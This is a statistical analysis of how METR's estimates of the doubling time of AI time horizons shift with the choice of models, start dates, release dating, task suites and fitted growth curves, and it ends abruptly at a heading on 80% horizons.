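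Analysts could use the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues presented in November 2026 to look for such a change. They would need to place the new tasks on the same difficulty scale as the old ones and see whether the curve stays straight. This requires reliable human times and a range of AIs that pass some of the long tasks and fail others. If every AI fails a task, the results show only that it is too hard for all of them, and its position on the curve depends mostly on the assumptions of the fit.

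## How the choice of AIs and start date changes the growth rate

Whatever method METR uses to convert passes and fails into time horizons, it then calculates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to a small number of points. Kwa and colleagues had 11 AIs over six years. The line fitted them very well (an R-squared of at least 0.96), but METR first had to choose which AIs to test, which of those to count as frontier AIs, where the period should start, and what date to give each AI.

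These choices matter most over short periods. The standard formula for the uncertainty in a fitted growth rate is

standard error of g = s / √(sum of (d − d̄)²)

where s is the typical distance of the points from the line, d is an AI's release date and d̄ is the average date. Suppose s is half a doubling. With 11 AIs spread evenly over six years, the standard error is 0.08 doublings a year. With six AIs spread over one year, it is 0.6. Six AIs that seem to double their time horizon every 3.5 months would then have a 95% interval from 2.4 to 6.8 months, which almost reaches the long-run figure of seven.

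### Doubling times by period and task suite

METR published most of the figures below when it introduced TH1.1, and the first row is from the original paper. A record-setter is an AI with a longer time horizon than every earlier release. METR counts 17 record-setters in total in TH1.0 and 11 in TH1.1, and the other counts follow from the release dates.

| AIs released | Task suite | Record-setters | Doubling time | 95% interval |
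|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2025 | TH1.0 | 11 AIs in the fit | 212 days (7.0 months) | 171–249 days |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.0 | 17 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
| 2019 to November 2025 | TH1.1, with TH1.0 for three older AIs | 14 | 197 days (6.5 months) | not published |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.0 | 14 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
| 2023 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 11 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
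| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.0 | 12 | 109 days (3.6 months) | not published |
| 2024 to November 2025 | TH1.1 | 9 | 89 days (2.9 months) | not published |

A later start gives a shorter doubling time in both suites. The original estimate for 2024 and early 2025 used only six AIs, and Kwa and colleagues found the gap between those AIs and the long-run trend hard to distinguish from noise. They suggested that future work use change-point analysis, which tests whether a trend changes slope at some date. Without such a test, an analyst can see where the points begin to climb, start the line there, and find an acceleration partly because of that choice.

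The difference in growth rate between the two suites comes largely from the AIs at the start of the period. In TH1.1, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, or 0.6 and 1.2 doublings. These are the only 2023 AIs in the trend, so lowering their estimates makes the trend line steeper. Their time horizons are between about three and nine minutes, a range where tasks that take humans longer are hardly more difficult for AIs and estimates are unstable.

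The new figure of 131 days falls just inside the TH1.0 interval of 129 to 211 days. This agreement is weaker than it seems, because the interval describes how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share 155 tasks.

Forecasts depend heavily on the start date. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Cotra calculated that growth at the 2019–2025 rate would increase the horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, then raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster. The same calculation gives about 41 hours with a doubling time of 131 days, and about 110 hours with a doubling time of 89 days.

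### Two growth rates for 2024

Published doubling times for 2024 differ widely. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave about 185 days for 2024, while METR's paper gives 104 days for AIs from 2024. Greenblatt also gave doubling times of about 135 days for 2025 up to August and about 210 days historically.

The time horizons in METR's paper suggest why the growth rate depends on which AI the trend starts from. GPT-4's November 2023 version had a time horizon of 8.6 minutes, and o1 reached 39 minutes in December 2024. That is 2.2 doublings in 395 days, or one every 180 days, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. But the paper's first AI from 2024, Claude 3 Opus, had a time horizon of 6.4 minutes. Starting from it gives 2.6 doublings in 276 days, or one every 106 days.

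Fitting a line doesn't remove the difference. The paper lists the time horizons of five AIs from 2024 alongside that of the November 2023 GPT-4, and least-squares lines through them give these results:

| AIs in the fit | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 | 107 days |
| The same without Claude 3 Opus | 113 days |
| All five, plus GPT-4 (November 2023) | 155 days |
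| GPT-4 (November 2023) and the four AIs that later set records | 174 days |

Adding an AI released eight weeks before the start of 2024 lengthens the doubling time from 107 days to 155. Fitting only the AIs that set a record then lengthens it to 174 days, because this excludes Claude 3 Opus, which was weaker than the GPT-4 version that preceded it. The 174-day line is the better choice for a claim about the frontier because it shows how quickly the record rose, including the six months in which no AI beat GPT-4. The 107-day line shows how quickly the AIs released in 2024 improved on one another.

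Doubling times for 2025 also depend on which AIs are included. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which argues that time horizons now grow about tenfold a year, cites a doubling time of about three months for 2025 alone and four months for 2024 and 2025 together. METR's first TH1.1 estimates included only four AIs from 2025 that set a new record: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A least-squares fit to these four gives a doubling time of 120 days, which rises to 158 days without Claude 3.7 Sonnet and falls to 95 days without Opus 4.5.

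### Leaving out one AI at a time

Kwa and colleagues tested their forecast by resampling the AIs at random rather than dropping each one in turn, a common way to test a regression on so few points. Resampling measures how much the forecast depends on the collection of AIs as a whole, but it doesn't identify which AIs affect the forecast most.

METR's published estimates are enough for a leave-one-out check of the TH1.0 trend from 2023 onwards. A line through 13 of the 14 record-setters has a doubling time of 166 days, almost the same as METR's 165. (The missing one is o1-preview, which is near the middle of the line and hardly affects its slope.)

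| AI left out | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 166 days |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 144 days |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 173 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 173 days |
| Any one of the other ten | 165–168 days |

Among the AIs since 2023, the first GPT-4 has the most influence on the trend because it is nearly eight months older than the next AI and well above the line. Removing it changes the doubling time by only 13%, so the trend doesn't depend on any single AI.

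Without the two GPT-4 versions, the trend line starts in 2024 and the doubling time falls to 131 days (4.3 months). METR's figure for that period is 109 days. The cause of the difference is unclear, though METR may have used a slightly different set of AIs. In its July 2025 comparison of domains, METR had estimated a doubling time of about four months since 2024, which is closer to 131 days than to 109.

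### Why picking the highest estimates creates a bias

METR doesn't test every AI, and it warns on its results page that the estimates shouldn't be treated as a complete record of the most capable AIs. It prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent AIs without an estimate. If METR doesn't test an AI that would have set a record, progress can look slower until it tests a later one that does.

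Choosing the best-performing AIs after testing inflates their estimates. If several AIs are equally able, the highest estimate usually belongs to the one whose measurement error was most favourable, and a trend through the record-setters keeps that estimate and drops the others. Choosing promising AIs before testing does not have this effect, because nobody yet knows which measurement errors will be favourable.

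Suppose a group of AIs have the same true time horizon, and METR measures each with an independent error of half a doubling (one standard deviation of a normal distribution). The highest estimate then exceeds the truth by these average amounts:

| AIs tested | Average excess | Overestimate of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 doublings | 0% |
| 2 | 0.28 doublings | 22% |
| 4 | 0.51 doublings | 43% |
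| 8 | 0.71 doublings | 64% |
| 16 | 0.88 doublings | 84% |

If METR tested four such AIs every year, every record would be about half a doubling too high, which would raise the trend line without changing its slope. If the number tested each year grew from one to eight, the growth would add 0.7 doublings to the measured rise and make the line steeper. Spread over six years, that growth would make a true doubling time of seven months look like 6.5 months. If it happened within one year, seven months would look like five.

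The bias also grows when the measurements become noisier, even if METR tests the same number of AIs. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet corresponds to an error of 0.44 doublings, and the much wider interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to 0.93. If four equally able AIs were tested at each date, this increase in error would raise the average amount by which the highest measurement exceeds the true time horizon from 0.45 doublings to 0.96.

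That calculation exaggerates the problem, because the AIs share much of their error, and a shared error does not change which AI ranks higher. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, only about 55% of the excess remains, and the bias grows by 0.28 doublings instead of 0.51. Subtracting those 0.28 doublings from the rise between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 lengthens the doubling time from 3.2 months to 3.4.

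The bias is negligible when one AI is clearly ahead. If the best AI has a true time horizon four times as long as its nearest rival's, independent errors of half a doubling would reverse their order about once in 400 comparisons. The bias is also small over the full period since 2019, during which time horizons have doubled about 14 times.

METR's revised estimates provide a partial test of whether luck inflated the TH1.0 records. If it had, the estimates should have tended to fall when METR measured the AIs again. Instead, they rose by 7% to 55% for all four of the 2025 record-setters that METR re-estimated for TH1.1. This is evidence against a large bias, but it is weak because most of the tasks were the same, so a lucky match between an AI and those tasks would carry over.

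Counting only record-setting AIs can still visibly change the latest point on the chart. On 20 February 2026, METR added estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are now 12 and 5.8 hours. A trend of record-setters uses only the Opus 4.6 estimate. The geometric mean of the two is 8.3 hours, about half a doubling below the Opus 4.6 estimate.

### Release dates, clusters and delays

METR dates each AI by its announcement, even when it tests the AI months later. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so METR tested later substitutes but kept the originals' announcement dates. The chart therefore shows when capabilities became public. A developer may have finished an AI long before announcing it, and may have more capable internal AIs.

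The delay between an AI's completion and its announcement affects the growth rate only if the delay changes over time. Suppose developers once announced AIs six months after completing them and now announce them after two. The completion dates would then span four months more than the announcement dates. Over six years, using completion dates would lengthen a doubling time of seven months to 7.4 months. Over a single year, it would lengthen a doubling time of 3.5 months to 4.7 months.

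Kwa and colleagues used estimated training dates in one of their checks. They found their results largely robust to the checks as a group, but did not publish a separate doubling time for this one. Dates affect the growth rate more over short periods. For example, OpenAI released a preview of o1 12 weeks before the full version, and METR tested both as separate AIs. If o1 had the preview's date in the line fitted to five AIs from 2024, the doubling time would fall from 107 days to 90.

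Delaying a single release has a similar effect. If Anthropic had announced Opus 4.5 two months later, the doubling time for the four TH1.1 record-setters of 2025 would have been 150 days instead of 120, with no change in any AI's ability. For the trend line fitted to 13 AIs from 2023 onward, the same delay would change the doubling time only from 166 days to 169.

Releases also come in clusters, partly because developers compete for attention. Claude Opus 4.1 set a TH1.0 record of 114 minutes on 5 August 2025, and GPT-5 beat it two days later with 138 minutes. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 173 minutes and Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes within five days of each other. Every AI counts equally in the fit, so two weeks with many releases can influence the line more than six months with few. Two releases in one week also provide almost no evidence about the speed of progress between them,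 because the second developer may already have been ahead.

Epoch AI dealt with this directly in its April 2026 study of whether progress had accelerated. It prepared the data in four ways:

- using only AIs that set a record on release;
- using the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records;
- recording the best available result on every day;
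- drawing straight lines between successive records and reading off a value for every day.

The last method is meant to stop frequent releases from looking like faster progress. Suppose the time horizon of the best AI that developers could build doubles every six months. If they release one AI a year, the best available AI is on average six months out of date. If they switch to monthly releases, it is only half a month out of date. The daily record therefore gains an extra 0.9 doublings during the switch, although the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed.

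Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four methods, including its finding that growth in METR's time horizons had sped up relative to a single straight trend from 2023. This is the best independent evidence that the speed-up doesn't come from the record-only rule. But Epoch AI compared how well different curves predict later results, and it did not estimate a doubling time under each rule. It also dropped observations to see whether another curve would then predict best, not to check whether the growth rate changed.

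No independent reanalyst appears to have published METR's doubling times under a range of rules for choosing frontier AIs and dating them. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis varied the human task times, so it doesn't cover these choices.

### Points that share the same tasks

The standard error formula assumes that each AI's distance from the line is independent of the others'. METR's data points violate this assumption because the AIs attempt the same tasks. AIs released around the same time also have similar time horizons, so their estimates depend on the same small part of the task suite.

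Seven AIs set TH1.0 records in 2025, and five of them had time horizons between one and four hours. If the suite's tasks of that length were unusually easy for AIs, all five estimates would be too high. The points would lie close to a steep line and look like independent evidence for it, even though they shared the same error.

Adding more AIs of similar ability does not fix this. To include the shared errors in the uncertainty of the growth rate, an analyst would have to resample the tasks repeatedly, using the same sample for all the AIs and refitting the whole trend each time.

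## Whether the earliest language models belong in the trend

Three of the AIs on METR's chart date from before 2023: GPT-2 (February 2019), GPT-3 (May 2020) and GPT-3.5 (March 2022). They cover the first four years of the trend, but they could do almost none of the tasks that METR uses to measure later AIs. The success rates below come from Kwa and colleagues, and the TH1.0 time horizons come from *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data.

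| AI | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40% | not run | not run | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% | 0% | 36.3 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% | 0% | 5.4 minutes |

This is a floor effect. A score of 0% shows that the tasks were too hard for GPT-3, but not by how much. Its HCAST results would be much the same whether its time horizon were one second or ten. The horizons of all three AIs therefore depend almost entirely on SWAA's single-step tasks.

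### Single answers and agent tasks

SWAA has five task families. In three, the AI picks from a list, for example the file most likely to contain a password or the team that should handle an alert. In the other two, it completes a single word of code or does simple arithmetic. Kwa and colleagues used a simple prompt with a few solved examples, and developed that prompt on a separate set of tasks. The task writers wrote the SWAA tasks without seeing how any AI performed on them.

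On HCAST and RE-Bench, most AIs instead ran in a basic scaffold that let them issue one Python or Bash command at a time. OpenAI's o1 struggled with tools, so it got a more elaborate scaffold that generated six possible commands at each step, scored each twice and ran the best. The researchers spent two to three weeks of engineering time adapting the setup for o1, and the same amount for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other AIs got minor changes at most.

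GPT-2 could not run in the scaffold because it can't take in enough text at once. Kwa and colleagues scored it zero on every HCAST and RE-Bench task, reasoning that the far more capable GPT-3 had scored zero. But GPT-3 scored zero partly because it had trouble using the scaffold. In one published example, it failed to put its commands in the required format even after a reminder.

However, Kwa and colleagues found that removing the assumed zeros had a negligible effect on their results. With a time horizon of 2.4 seconds and a slope parameter of 0.7, GPT-2's success curve gives it only a 2% chance of completing a ten-minute task, so assuming a zero on such a task adds almost no information.

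### How far small choices move a horizon of seconds

Guessing can inflate the early horizons. The multiple-choice tasks have four options, so a random answer is right 25% of the time, but METR fits its success curve as if guesses never succeeded. Suppose every SWAA task were multiple-choice. An AI that knew the answers to a third of the tasks and guessed the rest would score 50%. With a slope parameter of 1, it would know half the answers on tasks half as long as its measured time horizon. For GPT-2, that length would be 1.2 seconds instead of 2.4. The true effect is smaller because some SWAA tasks require a word of code or the answer to a sum, which are harder to guess. Kwa and colleagues say that guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and not enough to matter for their results.

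Prompt wording could matter about as much. If a different prompt raised or lowered GPT-2's success rate on SWAA by ten percentage points, its time horizon would move to roughly 4.2 or 1.4 seconds, assuming a slope parameter of 0.7.

The estimate for GPT-3.5 has a different problem, because the model's time horizon falls between the two sets of tasks. Most SWAA tasks take people two to 15 seconds, while most HCAST tasks take longer than four minutes. GPT-3.5 passed nearly all of the SWAA tasks and failed nearly all of the HCAST tasks. Its success rate must fall to 50% somewhere between 15 seconds and four minutes, but that range spans four doublings and contains few tasks. The estimate of 36 seconds therefore depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

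METR also timed people differently on the two sets. Its usual setup adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each recorded time, which is more than a two-second task itself takes. The SWAA web application therefore started the clock only after people had read the general instructions. As a result, the HCAST times include some overhead that the SWAA times leave out. Adding ten seconds to the early horizons would raise GPT-2's from 2.4 seconds to 12.4, more than two doublings, but GPT-3.5's only from 36 to 46.

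### The objection to joining the two ends

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* describes how much the three sets of tasks differ, and argues that they don't represent even everyday software engineering. The difference is greatest for the oldest AIs. At the start of METR's trend line, the time horizon measures whether a language model can give one correct answer. Later, it measures whether an agent can carry out a project, and both the scaffold and the method of timing people are different. A single straight line might therefore describe two separate abilities that happened to improve one after the other.

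METR justifies SWAA by saying that software work consists partly of such single steps, and that the longer tasks require them too. This makes SWAA more relevant than a general language test, but someone who knows which file to open may still be unable to fix the program. Kwa and colleagues themselves note a jump in success rates between SWAA and HCAST.

The growth rate also changes when the tasks used to measure it change. The time horizon doubled every 287 days from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5, whose estimates both rely on SWAA. It doubled every 115 days from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, where the estimates begin to rely on HCAST instead, and every 172 days from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. The faster growth from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 could be partly a result of changing the tasks, but it could equally reflect how much better GPT-4 was. Each of these rates depends on only two estimates.

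The early AIs also strongly affect the slope of the fitted line. In a least-squares fit, an AI's influence on the slope is proportional to how far its release date is from the average release date. For the AIs that set records in TH1.0, that average is early 2024. GPT-2 came out about five years earlier, and Opus 4.5 less than two years later. A twofold error in GPT-2's time horizon therefore changes the slope almost three times as much as the same error in Opus 4.5's.

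### Checking METR's reply

Thomas Kwa concedes in the January 2026 note for METR that SWAA is lower in quality than some easy benchmarks outside software, such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Kwa still considers SWAA good enough for the long-run trend as long as it isn't badly biased, because the trend's slope is similar whether GPT-2's time horizon is 0.5 or 3 seconds.

The TH1.0 estimates make it possible to check this. A least-squares line through 16 of the 17 record-setters (again without o1-preview) has a doubling time of 196 days, the same as METR's. Changing only the early AIs gives these results:

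| Change to the early AIs | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 196 days |
| GPT-2 at 0.5 seconds | 177 days |
| GPT-2 at 3 seconds | 198 days |
| GPT-2 left out | 183 days |
| GPT-3.5 at 15 seconds | 191 days |
| GPT-3.5 at 4 minutes | 205 days |
| All three horizons halved | 178 days |
| All three horizons doubled | 216 days |
| Ten seconds added to all three | 230 days |
| All three left out | 166 days |

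Kwa is right about GPT-2, because a sixfold difference in its time horizon changes the doubling time by only 21 days, from 5.8 months to 6.5. One of the paper's co-authors thought it unlikely that another benchmark would change GPT-2's or GPT-3's horizon by a factor of ten. Even a tenfold error in GPT-2's horizon alone would leave the doubling time between 170 and 230 days. Uncertainty about GPT-3.5 matters even less, because its release date is closer to the average.

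Errors that affect all three AIs change the doubling time more, and a flawed set of short tasks would produce errors of this kind. Doubling all three horizons lengthens the doubling time by 20 days, compared with nine days for doubling GPT-2's alone. The largest change in the table comes from the timing difference, which a reply about GPT-2 alone doesn't address. The ten-second correction is illustrative, and nobody has measured the right one. With that correction, the time horizon would still double every seven and a half months.

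The earliest models make the long-run doubling time uncertain by about a month in either direction, but they don't cast doubt on the steep rise. Leaving them out would make growth look faster, so METR did not exaggerate growth by including them.

### Removing the short tasks

Without SWAA, the trend has to start with GPT-4 in 2023. In the later version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 172 days for AIs from 2023 to 2025 on the longer tasks alone, compared with 207 days for the full period. The difference is within the margin of error.

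That margin is wide because a trend fitted to a short period gives imprecise estimates for earlier years. For example, the TH1.0 line through the record-setters from 2023 onwards has a doubling time of 166 days. Extended back to GPT-2's release, it predicts a time horizon of about 0.4 seconds. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 129 to 211 days, which corresponds to predictions from 0.03 to 2.5 seconds. GPT-2's measured time horizon of 2.4 seconds is just inside that range, at the end that corresponds to slower doubling.

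The line fits GPT-3.5 better than GPT-3. It predicts 41 seconds for GPT-3.5, compared with a measured 36, and 2.6 seconds for GPT-3, compared with a measured 8.9. The SWAA results are therefore compatible with the later trend, but a prediction that covers a hundredfold range is easy to match. This agreement can't establish that single answers and agent tasks measure the same ability.

Removing SWAA hardly changes the time horizons of recent AIs. Barry found for METR that they change by under 10%, which is at most about a seventh of a doubling. Every AI from GPT-4 onwards that METR ran on SWAA passed at least 97% of the attempts, so the tasks no longer distinguish between them. A critic who rejects SWAA altogether would have to give up the first four years of the trend, but would have little reason to revise the latest time horizons.

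### Joining the old and new estimates

METR did not re-estimate GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 when it introduced TH1.1. METR says it left out some AIs because they were no longer available, were far from the frontier when they came out, or would have needed significant changes to the scaffold's tool-calling. It names the three early AIs as examples of the last group.

The long TH1.1 trend is therefore "stitched" together using the TH1.0 estimates for the earliest models, and it fits a straight line slightly less well than the TH1.0 trend. Its doubling time is almost unchanged, but this supports the trend less than two full sets of measurements would, because the points that most affect the slope are the same in both trends.

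If the revision had lowered the three early AIs' time horizons by 35% or 57%, as it did for the two GPT-4 versions, the stitched trend would have a doubling time of about 185 or 175 days, respectively.

The tasks that METR added would probably have changed the early models' horizons very little, though. All 73 came from HCAST, which these models fail almost completely, and their horizons depend on SWAA instead. Old estimates are therefore easier to defend for GPT-2 than they would be for GPT-4.

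The effect of the change in software is harder to assess. For TH1.1, METR moved from Vivaria, its own system for running evaluations, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. METR ran five AIs on the original tasks in both systems to compare them. GPT-4o's time horizon was about a third shorter in Inspect (6.0 minutes) than in Vivaria (9.2 minutes), and METR found that its scores were significantly higher in Vivaria. The time horizons of three other AIs changed by less than 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about a third longer in Inspect. On the new tasks, GPT-4o's two estimates differed by only a minute.

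No such comparison exists for the three early AIs. Running them in Inspect would require building a new way for them to call tools, and their results might depend on how it was designed. The SWAA prompt needs no tools, so METR could more easily rerun just the SWAA tasks on the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 substitutes, if OpenAI still offers them.

Less obviously, the stitched line also mixes two evaluation systems within its new-task results. METR ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks in the old system, Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew those models. The line therefore combines three AIs on old tasks in Vivaria, two on new tasks in Vivaria, and nine on new tasks in Inspect. METR shows TH1.0 and TH1.1 as separate series on its results page. Calculating a growth rate within one series avoids the join, but only TH1.0 goes back before 2023, and it stops in November 2025.

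## Whether the data can tell steady growth from accelerating growth

A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the time horizons implies a constant doubling time. Its forecasts will be too low if growth is accelerating, which means the doubling time is shrinking, and too high if growth is about to level off.

METR's original paper compared its exponential trend with a straight line, which adds the same number of minutes to the time horizon every year, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR reported that the exponential fitted the AIs from 2019 to early 2025 much better than either. But growth could also speed up or slow down more gently. In February 2026, Jonas Moss tested several curves that do so in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and concluded that METR's data are not enough to choose between them.

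### One fit instead of two

METR estimates each AI's time horizon first and then treats the estimates as exact when it fits the trend. Moss fitted everything together. In notation close to that of the earlier sections, the model has three linked parts:

- p = σ(s(A − D)) is the probability that an AI of ability A completes a task of difficulty D.
- D = k + c log t + e is the task's difficulty. It rises with human time t, and e is how much harder the task is than others of the same length.
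- A = f(d) + u is the AI's ability. It follows a trend f over release dates d, and u is how much better the AI is than the trend for its date.

Each task has its own slope s, whereas METR gives each AI its own slope. A task with a large s separates strong AIs from weak ones cleanly.

The Bayesian fit starts with a prior for each unknown, a range of values considered plausible beforehand, and updates all the priors together using the AIs' passes and fails. Uncertainty about an AI's ability therefore adds to the uncertainty about the growth rate, and an AI with few informative results influences the trend less than it does in METR's regression.

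If an AI's results leave its ability uncertain, joint fitting pulls the estimate towards the trend for its release date. The estimated abilities thus depend slightly on the growth shape the analyst assumed. METR's first stage doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use release dates.

### Four shapes and a near-tie

Moss tried four shapes for f. Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so a steady rise in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon.

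| Shape of ability over time | Parameters | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Constant |
| Quadratic | 3 | Shrinks steadily |
| Power law | 3 | Shrinks or lengthens, depending on the exponent |
| Saturating | 4 | Eventually lengthens as ability nears a ceiling |

The linear shape is equivalent to METR's exponential trend. With it, Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. METR's TH1.1 figure for AIs since 2023 is 131 days, which is also 4.3 months, so METR's simpler two-stage method doesn't seem to distort the growth rate. Moss's interval is too narrow because he treated the human times as exact, but ErnestScribbler's reanalysis suggests that this has little effect on the doubling time.

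Moss compared the shapes by their expected log predictive density. This score estimates the probability a fit would give each result if that result had been left out of the fitting, then adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The four scores differed by at most about six points.

Six points is a very small difference for so much data. With 228 tasks and at least 11 AIs, there are roughly 2,500 AI-task pairs, and six points spread over them is like giving the correct outcome a probability of 50.12% instead of 50%. A few odd results could produce such a gap. For comparison, Korenblit, a data science student who extended Moss's work, used the same kind of score to compare two distributions for the noise in human times, and one scored 67 points better than the other.

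The four shapes nearly tie, so anyone who prefers one must rely mostly on reasons from outside the data. Those reasons may still make one shape more likely than the others. The score is also a weak test of the growth shape if it leaves out one result at a time, as such scores usually do. An AI's results on a couple of hundred other tasks already determine its ability quite well, so the trend hardly affects the prediction of the missing result. A harder test would leave out the newest AIs entirely and forecast their results from those of older ones.

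Two further results show how little can be learned from the data about the future. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, and the estimate of that date barely moved from the prior. The power law gave no support to growth slower than exponential, yet the saturating, S-shaped curve fitted about as well as the others. These last two findings are compatible because an S-shaped curve can rise quickly through all the existing AIs and flatten only after the most recent one.

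### How far apart the forecasts are

Moss calculated when each shape would reach 50% time horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has used it to predict when AI could automate coding.

| Shape | One month: average date (95% interval) | 125 years: average date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
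| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic forecasts are ten months apart at the first threshold and 31 months apart at the second. Each forecast's interval is calculated as if its growth curve had the right shape, so none of the intervals covers the uncertainty about the shape.

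Other researchers' forecasts can also leave out the possibility that the growth rate changes over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes METR's 131-day doubling time as an input and varies it over METR's confidence interval, but it treats each value as constant.

The dates also depend on whether a month means 730 clock hours or 167 working hours, as in METR's forecasts. Moss must have used clock hours, because counting back from September 2028 at 4.3 months per doubling then gives a time horizon of about 3.6 hours in December 2025. With working hours, the same calculation gives only 49 minutes, far below what METR measured. Reaching a working month takes about two fewer doublings, so the linear forecast would be nine months earlier, around December 2027.

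Moss's average dates are enough for a rough reconstruction of the linear and quadratic curves, assuming that both pass through 3.6 hours in December 2025:

| Date | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 0.02 seconds | about 5 seconds |
| December 2025 | 3.6 hours | 3.6 hours |
| February 2026 | 5.0 hours | 5.4 hours |
| June 2026 | 9.5 hours | 13 hours |
| December 2026 | 25 hours | 49 hours |

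The quadratic's doubling time is about 3.4 months at the end of 2025 and 2.1 months at the end of 2029. Its 2019 doubling time is especially uncertain because a small change in the curve alters it severalfold.

### The case for levelling off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that growth may soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier AIs, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By their estimate, the curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so the turning point had already passed.

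Later measurements count against this curve. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after the date of that point with a time horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling could hardly be above twice that, or 4.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 slightly exceeded 4.6 hours on the same task suite, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on TH1.1. GPT-5 also had a longer time horizon on TH1.1, but doubling that figure still gives a ceiling of only about seven hours.

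The fitting method explains much of the result. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so a five-minute error for GPT-2 counts as much as a five-minute error for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, even though the first is off by a factor of more than 100 and the second by about 3%. The early AIs therefore have almost no influence on the curve. METR gives another reason to distrust such fits. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

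Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which ability is the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning training that developers added from late 2024. Each follows its own S-curve. They estimated that the base curve was steepest in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would be steepest in June 2026. In this model, growth can look exponential for years because a new technology starts improving quickly as the old one levels off, and growth stops when no new technology follows.

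This is a more serious alternative, but later results have not tested it well because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Ge and colleagues say that they evaluated their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that they meant to offer a plausible alternative, not a refutation.

### The earlier AIs and the kink

Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that METR has data going back to GPT-2, and expected most of the other shapes to fit the earlier trend badly. Kwa guessed that the linear shape and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best.

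The reconstructed curves suggest that the older AIs are also hard to reconcile with a constant growth rate. Extended back at 4.3 months per doubling, the linear trend gives GPT-2 a time horizon about a hundredth of its measured 2.4 seconds, while the quadratic trend gives one of the right order of magnitude. A linear fit to all the AIs can avoid this problem with a slower growth rate, but then it underestimates how fast the recent ones improved.

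Moss refitted all four shapes to the combined TH1.0 and TH1.1 results, and their scores moved even closer together, differing by at most about three points. The longer record did not help tell the shapes apart, although Kwa had expected it to. It did show a kink, a fairly sudden change from slower to faster growth, that a single smooth trend did not fit well. Moss doubted that such old data were much use for forecasting and preferred the TH1.1 fit.

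A kink and a quadratic can fit the same past speed-up but give different forecasts. The quadratic spreads the acceleration over the whole period and continues it indefinitely. With a kink, the growth rate changes once and then stays constant, so the forecast is similar to that of a straight line fitted to the recent AIs.

Moss did not fit a broken line because the computation was slow, but Korenblit later did. In that fit, the slope rose from 0.41 to 3.14 at a break in early 2024. Korenblit then calculated stacking weights, which are the proportions for mixing two fits that best predict left-out results. The broken line received 64% of the weight against the straight line. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win" because the two fitted almost equally well.

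The date of the break is uncertain too. Moss would have placed it around the release of o1, in late 2024, and Epoch AI dated the acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024. A break chosen after looking at the data has the same weakness as a start date chosen that way.

A forecast depends more on what caused the speed-up than on which curve fits it best. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth to developers using a larger share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and reward. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, when that share is too large to keep rising so quickly. If the cause is instead that AIs are speeding up AI research, the acceleration could continue.

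### What an 80% time horizon means

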